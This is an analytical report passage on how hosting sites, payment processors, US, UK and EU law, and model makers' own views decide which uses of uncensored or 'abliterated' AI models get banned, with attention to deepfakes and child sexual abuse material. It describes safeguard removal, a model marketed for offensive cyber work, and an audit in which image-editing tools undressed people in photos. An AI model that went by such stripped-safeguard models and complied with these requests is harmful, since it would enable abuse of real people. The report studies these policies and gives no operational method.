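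One clause in Hugging Face's rules requires users to take "appropriate steps" before uploading a model to minimise the risk of its being used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas labels this a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply elsewhere. Read literally, the clause would be hard to comply with for anyone who removes every refusal from a model and publishes the result. Hugging Face hosts thousands of such models, so it evidently doesn't read the clause that way.

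### Models labelled uncensored

Hugging Face's policy does not ban models just for being uncensored. Its hacking clause applies to content "designed" for hacking, and Stokel-Walker points out that removing a model's safeguards does not prove that the maker designed it for attacks. According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can also decide case by case whether to moderate models that fit none of the policy's categories, so it could still act against uncensored models under the policy.

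The abliterated GLM-5.3 that Hugging Face removed in October 2026 had "for offensive cyber" in its name. Its maker, Audnai, kept a second abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site without those words in its name, and reported that this model refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Stokel-Walker also found a GLM-5.3 from another account, which described the model as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had written working ransomware in tests. The first two cases suggest that Hugging Face judges a model by its label, but the third model was still online in November, perhaps because nobody had reported it.

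Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that uncensored models are a magnet for "the bad guys". Determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but Woodward distinguishes this from offering the finished model to everyone. Weidmann, Heretic's developer, answered that abliteration only turns a model into "an answering machine". Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

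GitHub also judges projects by their purpose, but it explains that it does this by looking at context, including how a project's makers configure and market it. Its rule covers AI tools for making CSAM, violent extremist propaganda, or sexual images of people without their consent. GitHub would probably allow a general chatbot that refuses nothing, but not if its makers advertised it for making fake nudes.

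### Civitai from 2023 to 2026

Civitai's rules have changed much more often, nearly always under outside pressure. In late 2023 it let users post "bounties", which offered virtual currency for the best model of a style, character or real person. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that most of the real people requested were female celebrities and influencers, but at least one was a private person with no significant online presence.

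On 5 December 2023, 404 Media published an investigation of Civitai's own image generator, which ran on computers managed by the company OctoML. OctoML's executives had said internally that some of the pictures "could be categorized as child pornography". 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes two measures that Civitai introduced the same day.

The first measure was an embedding, a small file that steers an image model towards or away from something. Civitai applied it automatically to prompts with mature themes to keep the model from generating children. The company promised only to prevent this "as much as possible". The second measure blocked prompts that combined a celebrity's name with a sexual term. When 404 Media tested it, it worked for Taylor Swift and Miley Cyrus but not for some other celebrities, possibly because it relied on an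 incomplete list of names.

Both measures applied only to images generated on Civitai's site, not to models that people downloaded. OctoML went further than Civitai and blocked all explicit images, including lawful ones of adults, then ended its business relationship with Civitai. Civitai said it had found a possible replacement within days.

In April 2025, Civitai banned depictions of incest, self-harm, hypnosis, guns pointed at people, and fetishes involving bodily excretions. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* attributes the ban to pressure from card payment processors. Civitai still allowed models of real people, but made them harder to find and stopped their makers from earning money from them.

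In May, 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that the site had still lost its card processor and would stop taking cards on 23 May. On 22 May, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image of a real person, sexual or not. This included fan art of Indiana Jones if it looked like Harrison Ford. Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) calls the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners", and also cites new laws in the United States and the European Union.

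Payment companies had once been less strict. In 2023, according to 404 Media's *Stripe Forbids Sex Work, But Profits From Non-Consensual Porn*, the processor Stripe refused adult-industry customers but handled payments for sites that people used to make sexual deepfakes.

Civitai's rule on real people is much broader than Hugging Face's, but moderators can apply it more easily. They only have to recognise that a picture shows a real person, whereas Hugging Face's rule requires someone to find out whether that person agreed to it. Civitai also removed harmless portraits under its rule. It said it was working on ways to verify consent, which might allow some of them to return.

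Stability AI, which makes the Stable Diffusion image models, also prohibited sexually explicit uses from 31 July 2025. Civitai withdrew Stability AI's core models from its generator on 30 July to comply, according to its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025). In the same month a rival site, Tensor.Art, "temporarily" restricted pornographic and celebrity models. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* again names payment processors as the cause.

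In October 2025, Civitai (2025) announced a standalone site that accepted credit cards and had no sexual content, while the main site kept its adult material. In April 2026, the main address became the one without sexual content, and adult material moved to a separate site. TechTactician's *6 Sites Like Civitai* attributes the separation largely to payment processors as well.

### Banned models that moved to Hugging Face

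Civitai's ban on depicting real people affected a large collection of models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), a study from the same month of Civitai and Hugging Face, identified almost 35,000 downloadable models made to imitate specific people, most of them on Civitai. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from world-famous celebrities to Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers.

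Many of these models survived the ban because users had saved copies. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that people had uploaded thousands of them to Hugging Face. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported that they were still there more than a week later, including one designed to generate sexual images of an actress in which she looked like a teenager. After Transformer sent Hugging Face links to all the models it had reviewed, the company removed some but not others, and did not ban the accounts that had uploaded most of them. A spokeswoman said the company's team was always looking for content that broke the rules and asked people to report any they found.

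In June 2026, a second investigation, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official*, found that the model of the actress was gone, as was some or all of the other material from the accounts in the first article. Most of the accounts still existed. Another user was offering more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures, including members of Congress and a senior judge.

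Hugging Face sometimes acts without a journalist's help. In the public discussion *Illegal or restricted content*, no-mad, a member of its staff, told the owner of an online tool that the company had received several reports about it. The message, which was again a response to complaints, asked the owner to "put some guardrails in place" and warned of further action.

### The 2026 audit of online tools

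The tool in that discussion was a Space, a program on Hugging Face's site that lets visitors use a model in the browser without downloading it. Hugging Face could in principle control Spaces much more closely than downloaded models.

Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined safeguards on Hugging Face Spaces in *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the nonprofit AI Forensics. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most popular Spaces for 14 kinds of task and used a language model to review the code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% checked the finished picture, and none checked the user's request or uploaded photo. The researchers then asked the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a person in an AI-generated photo, and seven did so. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, notes that mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini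 refuse such requests.

To learn what people wanted from such tools, Bouchaud and Semenzin set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each visitor's request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they received 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Most of the sexual requests were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the photo, nearly always a woman. By the researchers' count, 6.7% of the sexual requests, or about 50, concerned a minor.

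They call the 73% a lower bound because they had not advertised the Spaces as sexual. It could also be too high. People ChatGPT has refused have a particular reason to try an unknown tool, while someone who only wants to remove a background can do that anywhere. Visitors who got an error message may also have reworded their request and sent it again, and it is unclear how many of the photos showed real people. Still, the figure is far too large for these explanations to eliminate the problem. Few of the targets were celebrities, so a list of famous names like Civitai's would have missed almost all of them.

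The audit had political consequences. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Sarah El Haïry, France's high commissioner for children, referred Hugging Face to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content. In the United States, Senator Margaret Hassan of the Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote to the company on 30 July. Her letter cites press reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards some developers use, but had said it could not technically filter requests or scan results across the whole site, and asks whether it had ever tried to do so.

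Hugging Face may be right that no single filter fits more than a million Spaces written by different people. But individual Spaces can check their own results, as 3% already do, usually with a ready-made checker that flags explicit pictures. Hugging Face could require such a checker in the image-editing Spaces it promotes most, though this would also block consensual adult images.

### Why rules for images are clearer

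Hosting sites write more precise rules for images and video than for text. One reason is that a picture can have an identifiable victim, while a chatbot's instructions for writing malware have no particular victim until someone uses them. Bouchaud and Semenzin object to intimate images of real people who did not consent, because the damage to the person's reputation and mental health is immediate. They take no position against pornography itself, including pornography made with AI, so people with opposite views on pornography can accept the distinction.

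Moderators can also use the legal definition of CSAM. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* quotes US law, which defines it as a "visual depiction" of sexually explicit conduct involving someone under 18. Written stories fall outside that definition. Dangerous answers about chemistry or computer security have no equally settled definition, since the same paragraph may help a student or a criminal.

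Image models are also easier to check than text models. Their makers often display sample pictures on the model's page, and many of the deepfake models that Transformer found had file names that included the target's name and indicated a sexual purpose. A moderator can learn much less from the label "uncensored" on a text model, and even after questioning the model at length may not know what its users will ask.

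None of this makes enforcement more likely. Hugging Face's rule on intimate images is among its clearest, yet the company left obvious violations online for months.

### What sexual image models leave out of their training

An image model can combine things it learned separately, so a developer who wants to prevent CSAM has to leave either children or adult sexual content out of the training data. Stability AI tried removing sexual images for Stable Diffusion 2, but Creţu and colleagues cite later work showing that the model could still produce explicit content.

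The makers of an openly sexual model cannot leave sexual content out of its training data without ruining their product. They can only leave out depictions of children, as the child-safety organisation Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human recommend for any training set that contains adult sexual content. Little is known about whether hobbyists follow this advice. Even larger developers document their safeguards poorly. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that developers of open video models rarely report what they do to prevent misuse.

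### Whether leaving out children works

In December 2025, Creţu and colleagues tested how well this kind of filtering protects, using images of children wearing glasses as a harmless substitute. They first compared more than 20 automatic methods for finding children in pictures and captions. Even the best would miss millions of images of children in the very large collections developers commonly use.

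They then trained models on filtered and unfiltered collections and measured how many attempts a user would need to get the unwanted picture. If each attempt succeeds with probability *r*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ

If a filter cuts *r* from 50% to 25%, a user who tries 12 times still has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual results were roughly similar. Filtering made the picture harder to get, but at most 12 attempts were enough to produce it with high probability. Raters judged the children in images from filtered models to be at least six years older than those from unfiltered ones, so the filter did change what the models had learned.

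With an open-weight model, even that effect was temporary. After the team trained the filtered models further on ordinary pictures of children, these models needed about as many attempts as the unfiltered ones. The same approach worked on a model whose training data had contained no children. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering gives limited protection to closed models and none to open-weight ones. The filtered models were also worse at drawing playgrounds and tended not to show young women when asked for a "woman" or "mother".

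Glasses are easy to add to a face, and a combination that differs more from the training data could be harder for a model to produce. In most countries, nobody can lawfully check this directly. But the finding about further training depends less on the substitute, because someone who retrains a model can supply whatever it lacks.

### A few video models

People misuse some open models more than others, which one would not expect if anyone could undo a safeguard. Kamachee and colleagues identified the ten most popular families of open video models in October 2025 and searched for their names on six Reddit forums, on Civitai, and on a site that archives Civitai models. The table gives the share of results for Wan 2, an Alibaba model family.

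| Where they searched | Share of non-sexual results | Share of sexual results |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit forums | 15.8% | 40.1% |
| Models on Civitai and the archive | 41.2% | 62.0% |
| Videos on Civitai | 90.6% | 94.1% |

Wan 2 has the largest share of the sexual results on Civitai, but on Reddit an older model, Stable Video Diffusion, had an even larger share, at 45.5%. The last row is weaker evidence than it looks because Wan 2 also accounts for nearly all the non-sexual videos. The study counts sexual content of every kind, on the assumption that non-consensual content follows the same pattern. This is plausible, since a model that produces convincing nudity can do so with any face, but the study does not measure it.

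Kamachee and colleagues see a pattern from 2022 repeating. OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Stability AI's Stable Diffusion came out within months of each other, and both could make realistic pictures. OpenAI removed explicit images from the training data, filtered requests and results, and kept the model on its own computers. Stability AI trained on poorly filtered web data and published the weights with a filter that users could switch off. People then used Stable Diffusion to make intimate deepfakes on a large scale, while the researchers know of no comparable misuse of DALL-E 2. Because the two companies differed in several ways, the comparison can't isolate the effect of each precaution.

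This fits with the filtering study better than it first appears to. Creţu and colleagues found that a determined person could get round a filter. Kamachee and colleagues looked at what large numbers of people use, and most choose whatever already works. A precaution that an expert can get round in an hour may still put off a schoolboy who wants a fake picture of a classmate, at least until an expert publishes the altered model. That is why Kamachee and colleagues consider the hosting sites so important.

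### Moderators' rules and users' opinions

Chatbot roleplay sites have had to write rules for text. JanitorAI, where users create characters for others to talk to, has separate policies on minors, family relationships, animals, and suicide and self-harm. The policy on minors covers characters' appearance and described age, as well as "minor-coded" characters. It has to look beyond stated age because a writer can call any character 18. The policy on suicide covers glorifying or encouraging it, but doesn't ban the subject entirely.

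These are moderators' rules, and a user who breaks them can lose a character or an account. Forum comments aren't binding and tend to be more permissive. People who run models at home often argue that any list of forbidden subjects will grow once somebody has the power to write it. Some would still forbid a subject like nuclear weapons. Others reply that a model only repeats what is already public, or that refusals now protect companies from lawsuits more than they prevent misuse.

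Users of image sites complain mostly about losing lawful material. When OctoML blocked explicit pictures in 2023, one Civitai user wrote that sexual content had "made Civitai unique". Another thought the new embedding meant to prevent images of minors was "a little shady" because it came with no named author and little explanation. None of the comments that 404 Media quotes defended sexual images of children. But a journalist selected those comments, and people who would defend such images have good reason not to do so under a traceable name.

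### The dispute over fiction

The rules differ most on written sexual fiction about minors. GitHub bans sexualised depictions of minors in any form, including "textual fantasies", cartoons and AI-generated content. Hugging Face bans "any sexual content involving minors", which seems broad enough to include stories but does not mention fiction. The roleplay founder described earlier moderated the pictures on his site but not users' text.

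People who would allow such text argue that it has no victim, because an invented character can't be hurt, whereas a photograph of abuse records a crime and a deepfake harms the child whose face it shows. They also worry about how far a ban would extend, since a filter that blocks the subject will also block novels and survivors' memoirs that describe abuse. Some add that fiction might divert people from harming real children, which the psychiatrist Jacob Appel thought possible.

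The objection about literature is a good one against crude filters, but a rule can avoid much of it by forbidding text that sexualises a child rather than text that mentions abuse. GitHub and the makers of AI Dungeon both word their rules roughly this way, though the distinction is harder to apply to millions of private conversations than to write down.

Supporters of a ban answer that a story can cause harm even if it depicts no real victim. Creţu and colleagues warn that generated images may make sexual exploitation seem normal and desensitise people to it, and the same could be true of stories. Unlike a book, a chatbot answers, adapts to the reader and can continue indefinitely, so a user could rehearse approaching a child. A moderator reading a story also cannot tell whether the character is invented or based on a real person.

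Both sides make claims about how the text affects readers, and there is little evidence for either. The case for a ban would be much weaker if the text reduced abuse, but few people would defend it on grounds of free expression if it encouraged even a small number of readers to commit abuse. Creţu and colleagues note that the law on drawings and other fictional depictions varies by country, so a site with users around the world has to choose its own rule or adopt the strictest one it faces.

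## Why some bans survive: law, payment, hosting and conscience

Makers of uncensored models may still forbid some uses because they fear prosecution or a lawsuit, because they depend on a card payment processor or a site that hosts their files, or because they object to those uses themselves. These motives would lead different makers to ban different things.

| Explanation | Bans it predicts | Who should have them |
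|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | Content that is illegal in itself, but not instructions that are illegal only with criminal intent | Companies and people who produce or store the content and whom the authorities can find |
| Payment companies | Anything that could embarrass a card network, including some lawful sexual content | Businesses that take cards |
| Hosting sites | Whatever the site removes | Anyone who publishes there, including hobbyists |
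| The maker's own limits | Different things for different makers, sometimes at a cost to the maker | Anyone |

### Sexual images of children in US law

US federal law bans sexual images of real children outright. Under one of the main statutes, possession carries up to 10 years in prison, and more if the child is under 12. Distribution by someone with an earlier conviction for a similar crime carries 15 to 40 years. Prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew what the images were, but not that the defendant planned to do anything with them.

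Images of invented children are harder to prohibit. In 1996, Congress banned computer images that merely appeared to show a child. The Supreme Court struck down the ban in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) because it covered pictures that were not obscene and involved no real child. In 2003, Congress passed a new provision, *Obscene visual representations of the sexual abuse of children*, based on obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. It applies to pictures of any kind, including drawings and cartoons.

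In the main version of this offence, the prosecutor must prove that the picture is obscene. The Seventh Circuit's *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) sets out the usual test. The average person, applying community standards, must find that the work as a whole appeals to a "prurient" interest in sex. The work must also show sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lack serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

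Prosecutors say Anderegg used Stable Diffusion on his own laptop to make sexual images of invented children. They charged him with producing, distributing and possessing the images, and with sending some to a minor. The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the appeals court upheld that decision on 25 August 2026. The Supreme Court held in 1969 that people may keep obscene material at home, and the exception it made in 1990 covers only images of real children. The appeals judges had "some concerns" about these distinctions but said that only the Supreme Court could change them. Calvert (2026) argues in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI* that the Court now needs to do so.

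The law treats receiving such images differently from keeping them. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a conviction for receiving obscene anime pictures and held that it made no difference whether the children depicted were real or fictional. Seaton's lawyers asked the Supreme Court to hear the case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Hall and Carpenter, 2026).

Bans on pictures based on a real child are less disputed. A legal scholar writing for Route Fifty (2025) thinks Supreme Court rulings almost certainly allow a ban on sexual deepfakes of actual minors.

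These statutes give a company like Venice, which generates pictures on computers it controls, a strong reason to block sexual images of children, because it could be accused of producing and distributing each one. A hobbyist who publishes a model's weights does not produce any pictures, and none of the statutes mentions the tools used to make them. A prosecutor would have to show that the hobbyist meant to help someone commit the crime.

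The statutes also cover only pictures. Written stories can still be obscene under older laws, and in 2022 another federal appeals court upheld most of a Texas man's convictions over a website of stories about child sexual abuse. But such prosecutions are rare, and the outcome depends on the obscenity test. The roleplay founder who moderated the pictures on his site but not the text fits this difference in legal risk. If he objected to the subject itself, he would presumably have moderated both.

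### Sexual deepfakes of adults

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, is the main US federal law on sexual deepfakes. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) lists seven offences, all of which involve publishing or threatening to publish an intimate image. For a deepfake of an adult, the prosecutor must show that the person did not consent and that the publisher intended or caused harm. The maximum sentence is two years, or three if the image shows a minor.

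The Act also requires websites that mainly carry users' content to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. The Congressional Research Service noted that one reading of the text would limit this duty to authentic images. The Federal Trade Commission began enforcing the duty in May 2026 and applies it to images "real or fake", according to its *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026).

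Neither part of the Act forbids making deepfakes or offering a tool that makes them. If someone uploads a model designed to imitate an actress, she can demand the removal of a fake nude shown on the model's page, but the Act gives her no clear right to have the model itself removed.

The law is a poor explanation for why Civitai removed every model of a real person. Civitai announced the change three days after Trump signed the Take It Down Act and cited new laws as one reason. But the Act's removal duty was still a year away, and the Act has never applied to harmless portraits.

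### British and European rules on tools

Britain and the European Union now regulate the tools for making intimate deepfakes as well as the images themselves. In Britain, creating an intimate deepfake of an adult without consent has been a crime since 6 February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Intimate image-related offences in Data (Use and Access) Act enter into force*). Since 29 June, making or supplying a tool for creating such images has also been an offence under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, with a maximum sentence of three years.

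The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker intended the tool for this use. Makers have a defence if they prove they took "all reasonable steps" to prevent images of people who had not consented. A sentence on a model card would probably not be enough. The offence does not require a sale, so it can apply to a hobbyist. It also covers UK nationals who act abroad.

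A separate section of the Act, on "child sexual abuse image-generators", criminalises making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool for creating CSAM, with a maximum sentence of five years. The definition of a tool includes programs, electronic files and online services. Parliament passed the Act in April 2026, but the official text still marks this section as not in force. The law firm DWF (2026) explains in *Crime and Policing Act 2026* that only some of the Act's provisions took effect in June.

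The British government says in its factsheet on child sexual abuse material that the offence targets offenders who adapt models to make such material, and that it "will not criminalise AI developers". An uncensored model not made for that purpose therefore seems to fall outside the offence. The government also says that offenders sell adapted models to one another at a considerable profit. Making the images was already illegal, so these sellers must have known that their customers would break the law.

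A European Commission report found a possible gap in the EU's AI Act, whose list of forbidden practices did not cover tools for making CSAM or intimate deepfakes, according to the Portuguese government notice *Comissão Europeia publica relatório anual sobre a revisão das proibições*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added both to the list from 2 December 2026. Companies that break these bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover.

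A provider breaks the new rules if it intends its system to make the forbidden material. It also breaks them if three conditions are met:

- the material is a foreseeable result that users can reproduce;
- they can produce it without significant technical changes to the system;
- the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate precautions.

The precautions can include cleaning the training data, training the system to refuse, and filtering requests and results. Under the regulation, a provider's duties after someone gets around these precautions depend partly on how it released the system, for example as open source.

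The AI Act's ban puts pressure on companies that offer uncensored image generators on websites, but its effect on hobbyists is less clear. The Act regulates the supply of "AI systems" as part of a commercial activity, so someone who publishes only model weights as a hobby can argue that the ban doesn't apply. Private users are also largely outside the Act, though national criminal law still applies to the images they make.

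The legal risk of testing for CSAM can also discourage American developers from checking whether their own bans work. Mithani (2025), in *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports a Stanford proposal to protect these developers. The European Union allows such tests where national law permits them, and the British Act lets a minister authorise them.

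### Instructions for weapons, drugs and hacking

No comparable US law bans information about weapons, drugs or hacking as such. A federal statute makes it a crime to teach people how to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, or to distribute the information, but only if the person doing so intends it to help someone commit a violent federal crime or knows that the recipient plans to commit one. A paragraph that is legal in a chemistry textbook could therefore be a crime to publish in a manual meant to help terrorists carry out attacks.

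The main federal computer crime law punishes people who break into computers or deliberately damage them, so writing malicious code without using it usually does not violate that law. Similarly, publishing a drug recipe is generally legal, but a person who supplies one to help a particular manufacturer can be guilty of aiding the crime or of conspiracy.

In extreme cases, the First Amendment does not protect publishers from being sued over crimes their books helped people commit. After a contract killer followed a book called *Hit Man*, the victims' families sued its publisher, Paladin Press. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that the First Amendment did not bar the lawsuit, and Paladin later settled. But Paladin had conceded, for that stage of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book, and few makers of AI models would concede the same about their models.

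A more recent Supreme Court decision also favours makers of general tools. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack argued that social media companies had helped the Islamic State by letting it use their services. The court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else and had not deliberately taken part in the attack. The maker of a chatbot that answers everyone could make a similar argument, though the case concerned a civil terrorism law, not AI.

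If intent matters this much, advertising can become evidence. Someone who publishes a model as a general assistant can point to its many lawful uses. This is harder for a seller like the maker of WormGPT, who advertised it for illegal uses. The importance of intent also gives makers a reason to ban illegal use on the model card, even if they can't enforce the ban, because it suggests an innocent purpose.

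Even a maker with no moral views who only wanted to avoid prison in the United States would block sexual images of children on an image service, because every such image could be a crime. The same maker would answer questions about malware and drug synthesis, but would avoid suggesting that customers use the answers illegally. The maker would also allow sex between invented adults, which is mostly legal. From outside, these choices would look much like a shared moral judgement that abusing children is worse than hacking.

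In Britain, possessing information likely to be useful to a terrorist is a crime even without a plan to use it, unless the person has a reasonable excuse. If legal risk alone explained the bans, British makers would be more likely than American ones to block bomb instructions. None of the makers described so far can be used to test this.

### Where legal risk is not enough

Fear of the law does not explain Nous Research's exceptions very well. No statute requires the company to count refusals about trafficking or self-harm as correct in its tests, and nobody would have prosecuted it for leaving those categories out. A company worried about criminal liability would also be more likely to list weapons of mass destruction than self-harm, since at least one statute covers teaching people to make such weapons.

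Self-harm content does carry a risk of lawsuits. In May 2025, three months before the Hermes 4 report, a federal judge in Florida let a mother proceed with a claim that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her son's suicide. Since January 2026, California has required operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The lawsuit and the law both concern companies that run a chatbot for the public. They might influence a companion service, but they are a weak reason to block such content in a downloadable model or in Abliteration's product for security testers.

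Legal duties that nobody enforces also fail to produce bans. Hugging Face's terms require some users to take steps to prevent their models from being used for child exploitation material, yet Heretic removes refusals without making an exception for such material. In June 2026, investigators found tools for making fake nudes on Hugging Face. The tools had gone online after Britain made creating such pictures a crime. The tools' makers may have lived elsewhere or expected nobody to identify them.

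### How card networks reach AI services

Visa and Mastercard usually deal with websites indirectly, by setting rules for the banks that accept card payments on behalf of businesses. The banks pass the rules on to payment processors such as Stripe, which pass them on to their customers. Visa or Mastercard can fine a bank for a customer's violations, and the bank can recover the money from the customer or close the account. Mastercard also runs a shared list of businesses that banks have dropped for serious violations. A business stays on the list for five years and has a hard time finding another bank while it is there.

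Mastercard's rules prohibit sales that are illegal or could damage its brand. One rule bans images that are "patently offensive" and lack serious artistic value, and lists sexual exploitation of a minor and non-consensual sexual behaviour as examples. Since October 2021, Mastercard has required banks to make sure sellers of adult content check the age and identity of the people shown, obtain their written consent, review the content before publication and deal with complaints within seven working days.

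These rules are hard to apply to AI-generated content. A seller can't check the age of an invented adult, and the person shown in a deepfake usually hasn't given written consent. The easiest way for a site to satisfy a nervous bank is to remove all depictions of real people, even harmless ones, as Civitai did.

Pressure from card networks is often indirect. In July 2025, the games store Steam removed some sexual games. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or demanded any restriction. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had never contacted it directly, but that Valve's payment processors had cited Mastercard's rule on brand damage. Each company in the chain has a reason to interpret the rules more strictly than the one before it, because it could lose its whole account over a mistake.

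This explains some bans that the law does not, such as Civitai's ban on pictures of adult hypnosis, which few laws forbid.

Payment pressure cannot explain much about what hobbyists block. Someone who gives weights away has no sales or merchant account, so a bank has nothing to cut off. If hobbyists collect donations through a site like Patreon, the site's payment processor has some influence over them, but they can leave the site and still publish. Sellers on crime forums usually avoid this pressure too, by taking cryptocurrency. The nine model cards examined earlier are consistent with this, since none contains the sort of list that a card network would demand.

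### What hosts can make people change

Hosts seem to influence where open-weight models go and how makers describe them more than what the models refuse, even though nearly every maker depends on a host and hosting could in principle explain hobbyists' bans as well as companies'. Hugging Face removed only one of Audnai's two GLM-5.3 models, the one with an offensive purpose in its name, so a maker who wants to avoid removal can choose a blander name.

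Hugging Face's hosting rules don't appear to be the main reason for bans, since neither Hartford's model cards nor Heretic's automatic text copies the host's list. Nous Research's list overlaps with Hugging Face's on harm to minors, but it also covers self-harm, and Hugging Face has no apparent reason to demand that a model refuse questions about that.

Hosts have more influence when they supply the computers as well as the storage. OctoML ran the machines behind Civitai's image generator, so it could block explicit pictures itself. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home does not depend on a host's computers.

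Hosts also have legal reasons for their rules. Under the British offence on intimate image generators, a company that stores a user's file is not guilty if it did not know what the file was and removed it promptly once it found out. The unimplemented section on CSAM generators has the same exception. This gives a host a reason to act on complaints but not to search its own site, and Hugging Face behaves roughly this way. Card networks have faced similar pressure. In 2022, a US judge refused to dismiss a claim that Visa had knowingly helped the owner of Pornhub make money from a video of a child. A rule that looks like a payment company's or a host's own choice may therefore be a response to legal risk.

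### Makers' own limits

The best evidence for a moral limit is a ban that nobody demanded and that works against the maker's own aims. The closest example is Hartford's refusal to train a Dolphin model on large numbers of unethical answers. More training would have made the model more compliant, no law clearly forbade it, and he was giving the model away. He may have been protecting his reputation, since he publishes under his own name, but he had already published models that he said would comply with unethical requests.

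Ilya626's decision to leave some refusals in place is harder to interpret. Keeping them lowered the model's score in a comparison that rewarded compliance, which suggests sincerity. But Ilya626's stated reason was as much about usefulness as morality. Leaving a refusal alone also takes less work than removing it.

Samantha refuses romance, which shows that a maker's preferences can have nothing to do with harm. Someone who knew only the rule might have thought it came from prudishness or legal caution.

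Conscience can also lead a maker to ban nothing, as it did with Weidmann. It therefore does not predict which harms a maker will block, and almost any choice can be attributed to it afterwards. It is a useful explanation only when the maker gave reasons in advance or gave something up.

Makers may also fear embarrassment, a motive separate from the other four. This could explain why the companion service founders promised safeguards after reporters showed them failures, and why Morais listed WormGPT's new bans while a journalist was investigating him. If embarrassment were the main cause, makers who use their real names would ban more than those who use pseudonyms. The few known cases do not clearly show this. Weidmann used his real name and banned nothing, while Ilya626 used a pseudonym and kept several refusals.

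### Cases that several explanations fit

The table compares the explanations on the most informative cases. "Possible" means the motive could have led to the same decision, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

| Case | Law | Payment | Hosting | Own limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venice blocks images that may include children in adult models | Fits | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Civitai removes all models of real people | Partly | Fits | No | Possible |
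| Civitai bans hypnosis and similar adult themes | No | Fits | No | Unlikely |
| A roleplay founder moderates pictures but not text | Fits | Possible | Possible | No |
| Nous Research rewards refusals on trafficking and self-harm | Weak | No | No | Fits |
| Abliteration withholds text on child sexual abuse and self-harm | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Hartford declines to train on unethical answers | Weak | No | No | Fits |
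| Samantha refuses romance | No | No | No | Fits, as a matter of taste |
| WormGPT adds bans after bad publicity | Possible | No | No | Possible |

Legal risk best explains why companies that run their own image generators ban sexual images of children. It also explains why these companies tend to be less strict about text and hacking, but it explains little about what people who only publish weights choose to block. Payment pressure best explains Civitai's broadest rules and bans on lawful sexual content generally, but it applies only where something is sold. Dependence on a host explains why models disappear or change their names, but it explains very few of the refusals in the models themselves. The maker's own views are usually the best explanation for those refusals, though often only because the other explanations fail.

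Bans on CSAM are the hardest to attribute to a single cause, because every motive leads a company to the same ban, whether it is disgust, fear of prison or fear of losing its bank. Venice has not said which reason mattered most for its rule on adult image models, and it may not have needed to decide.

The European rules that took effect on 2 December 2026 may help separate the effect of law from the other causes. They change the legal risk for companies that offer image generators in the EU, but not the card networks' rules or anyone's conscience. If those companies now add checks they lacked in November, while hobbyists and services outside the EU carry on as before, the law will be the most likely reason.

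## What the surviving bans show about agreed and disputed harms

Makers of uncensored models object to refusals more strongly than almost anyone else in AI. If even they forbid something, that seems like good evidence that people who disagree about most limits agree about this one. The strength of the evidence depends on which makers forbid which uses, and the record of these bans has many gaps.

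### Harms by kind of maker

The table brings together the rules described so far.

- **Banned** means that at least one maker of that kind has a rule against the subject. For Nous Research, it means that the company's test counts a refusal as correct.
- **Allowed** means that at least one maker has defended, advertised or published it.
- **Silent** means that the makers' known statements contain no rule on the subject, even if they promise a model that answers everything.
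- **Unknown** means that there is too little evidence to say.

| Harm | Nous Research | Hobbyists | Paid services | WormGPT (2023) | Hosting sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM | Banned | Silent | Banned, but one service allows text | Banned | Banned |
| Human trafficking | Banned | Silent | Unknown | Silent | Unknown |
| Self-harm | Banned | Silent | Banned by Abliteration | Silent | Banned by Civitai |
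| Sexual imagery of real people | Unknown | Allowed by some | Unknown | Silent | Banned |
| Mass-casualty weapons | Unknown | Silent | Unknown | Silent | Unknown |
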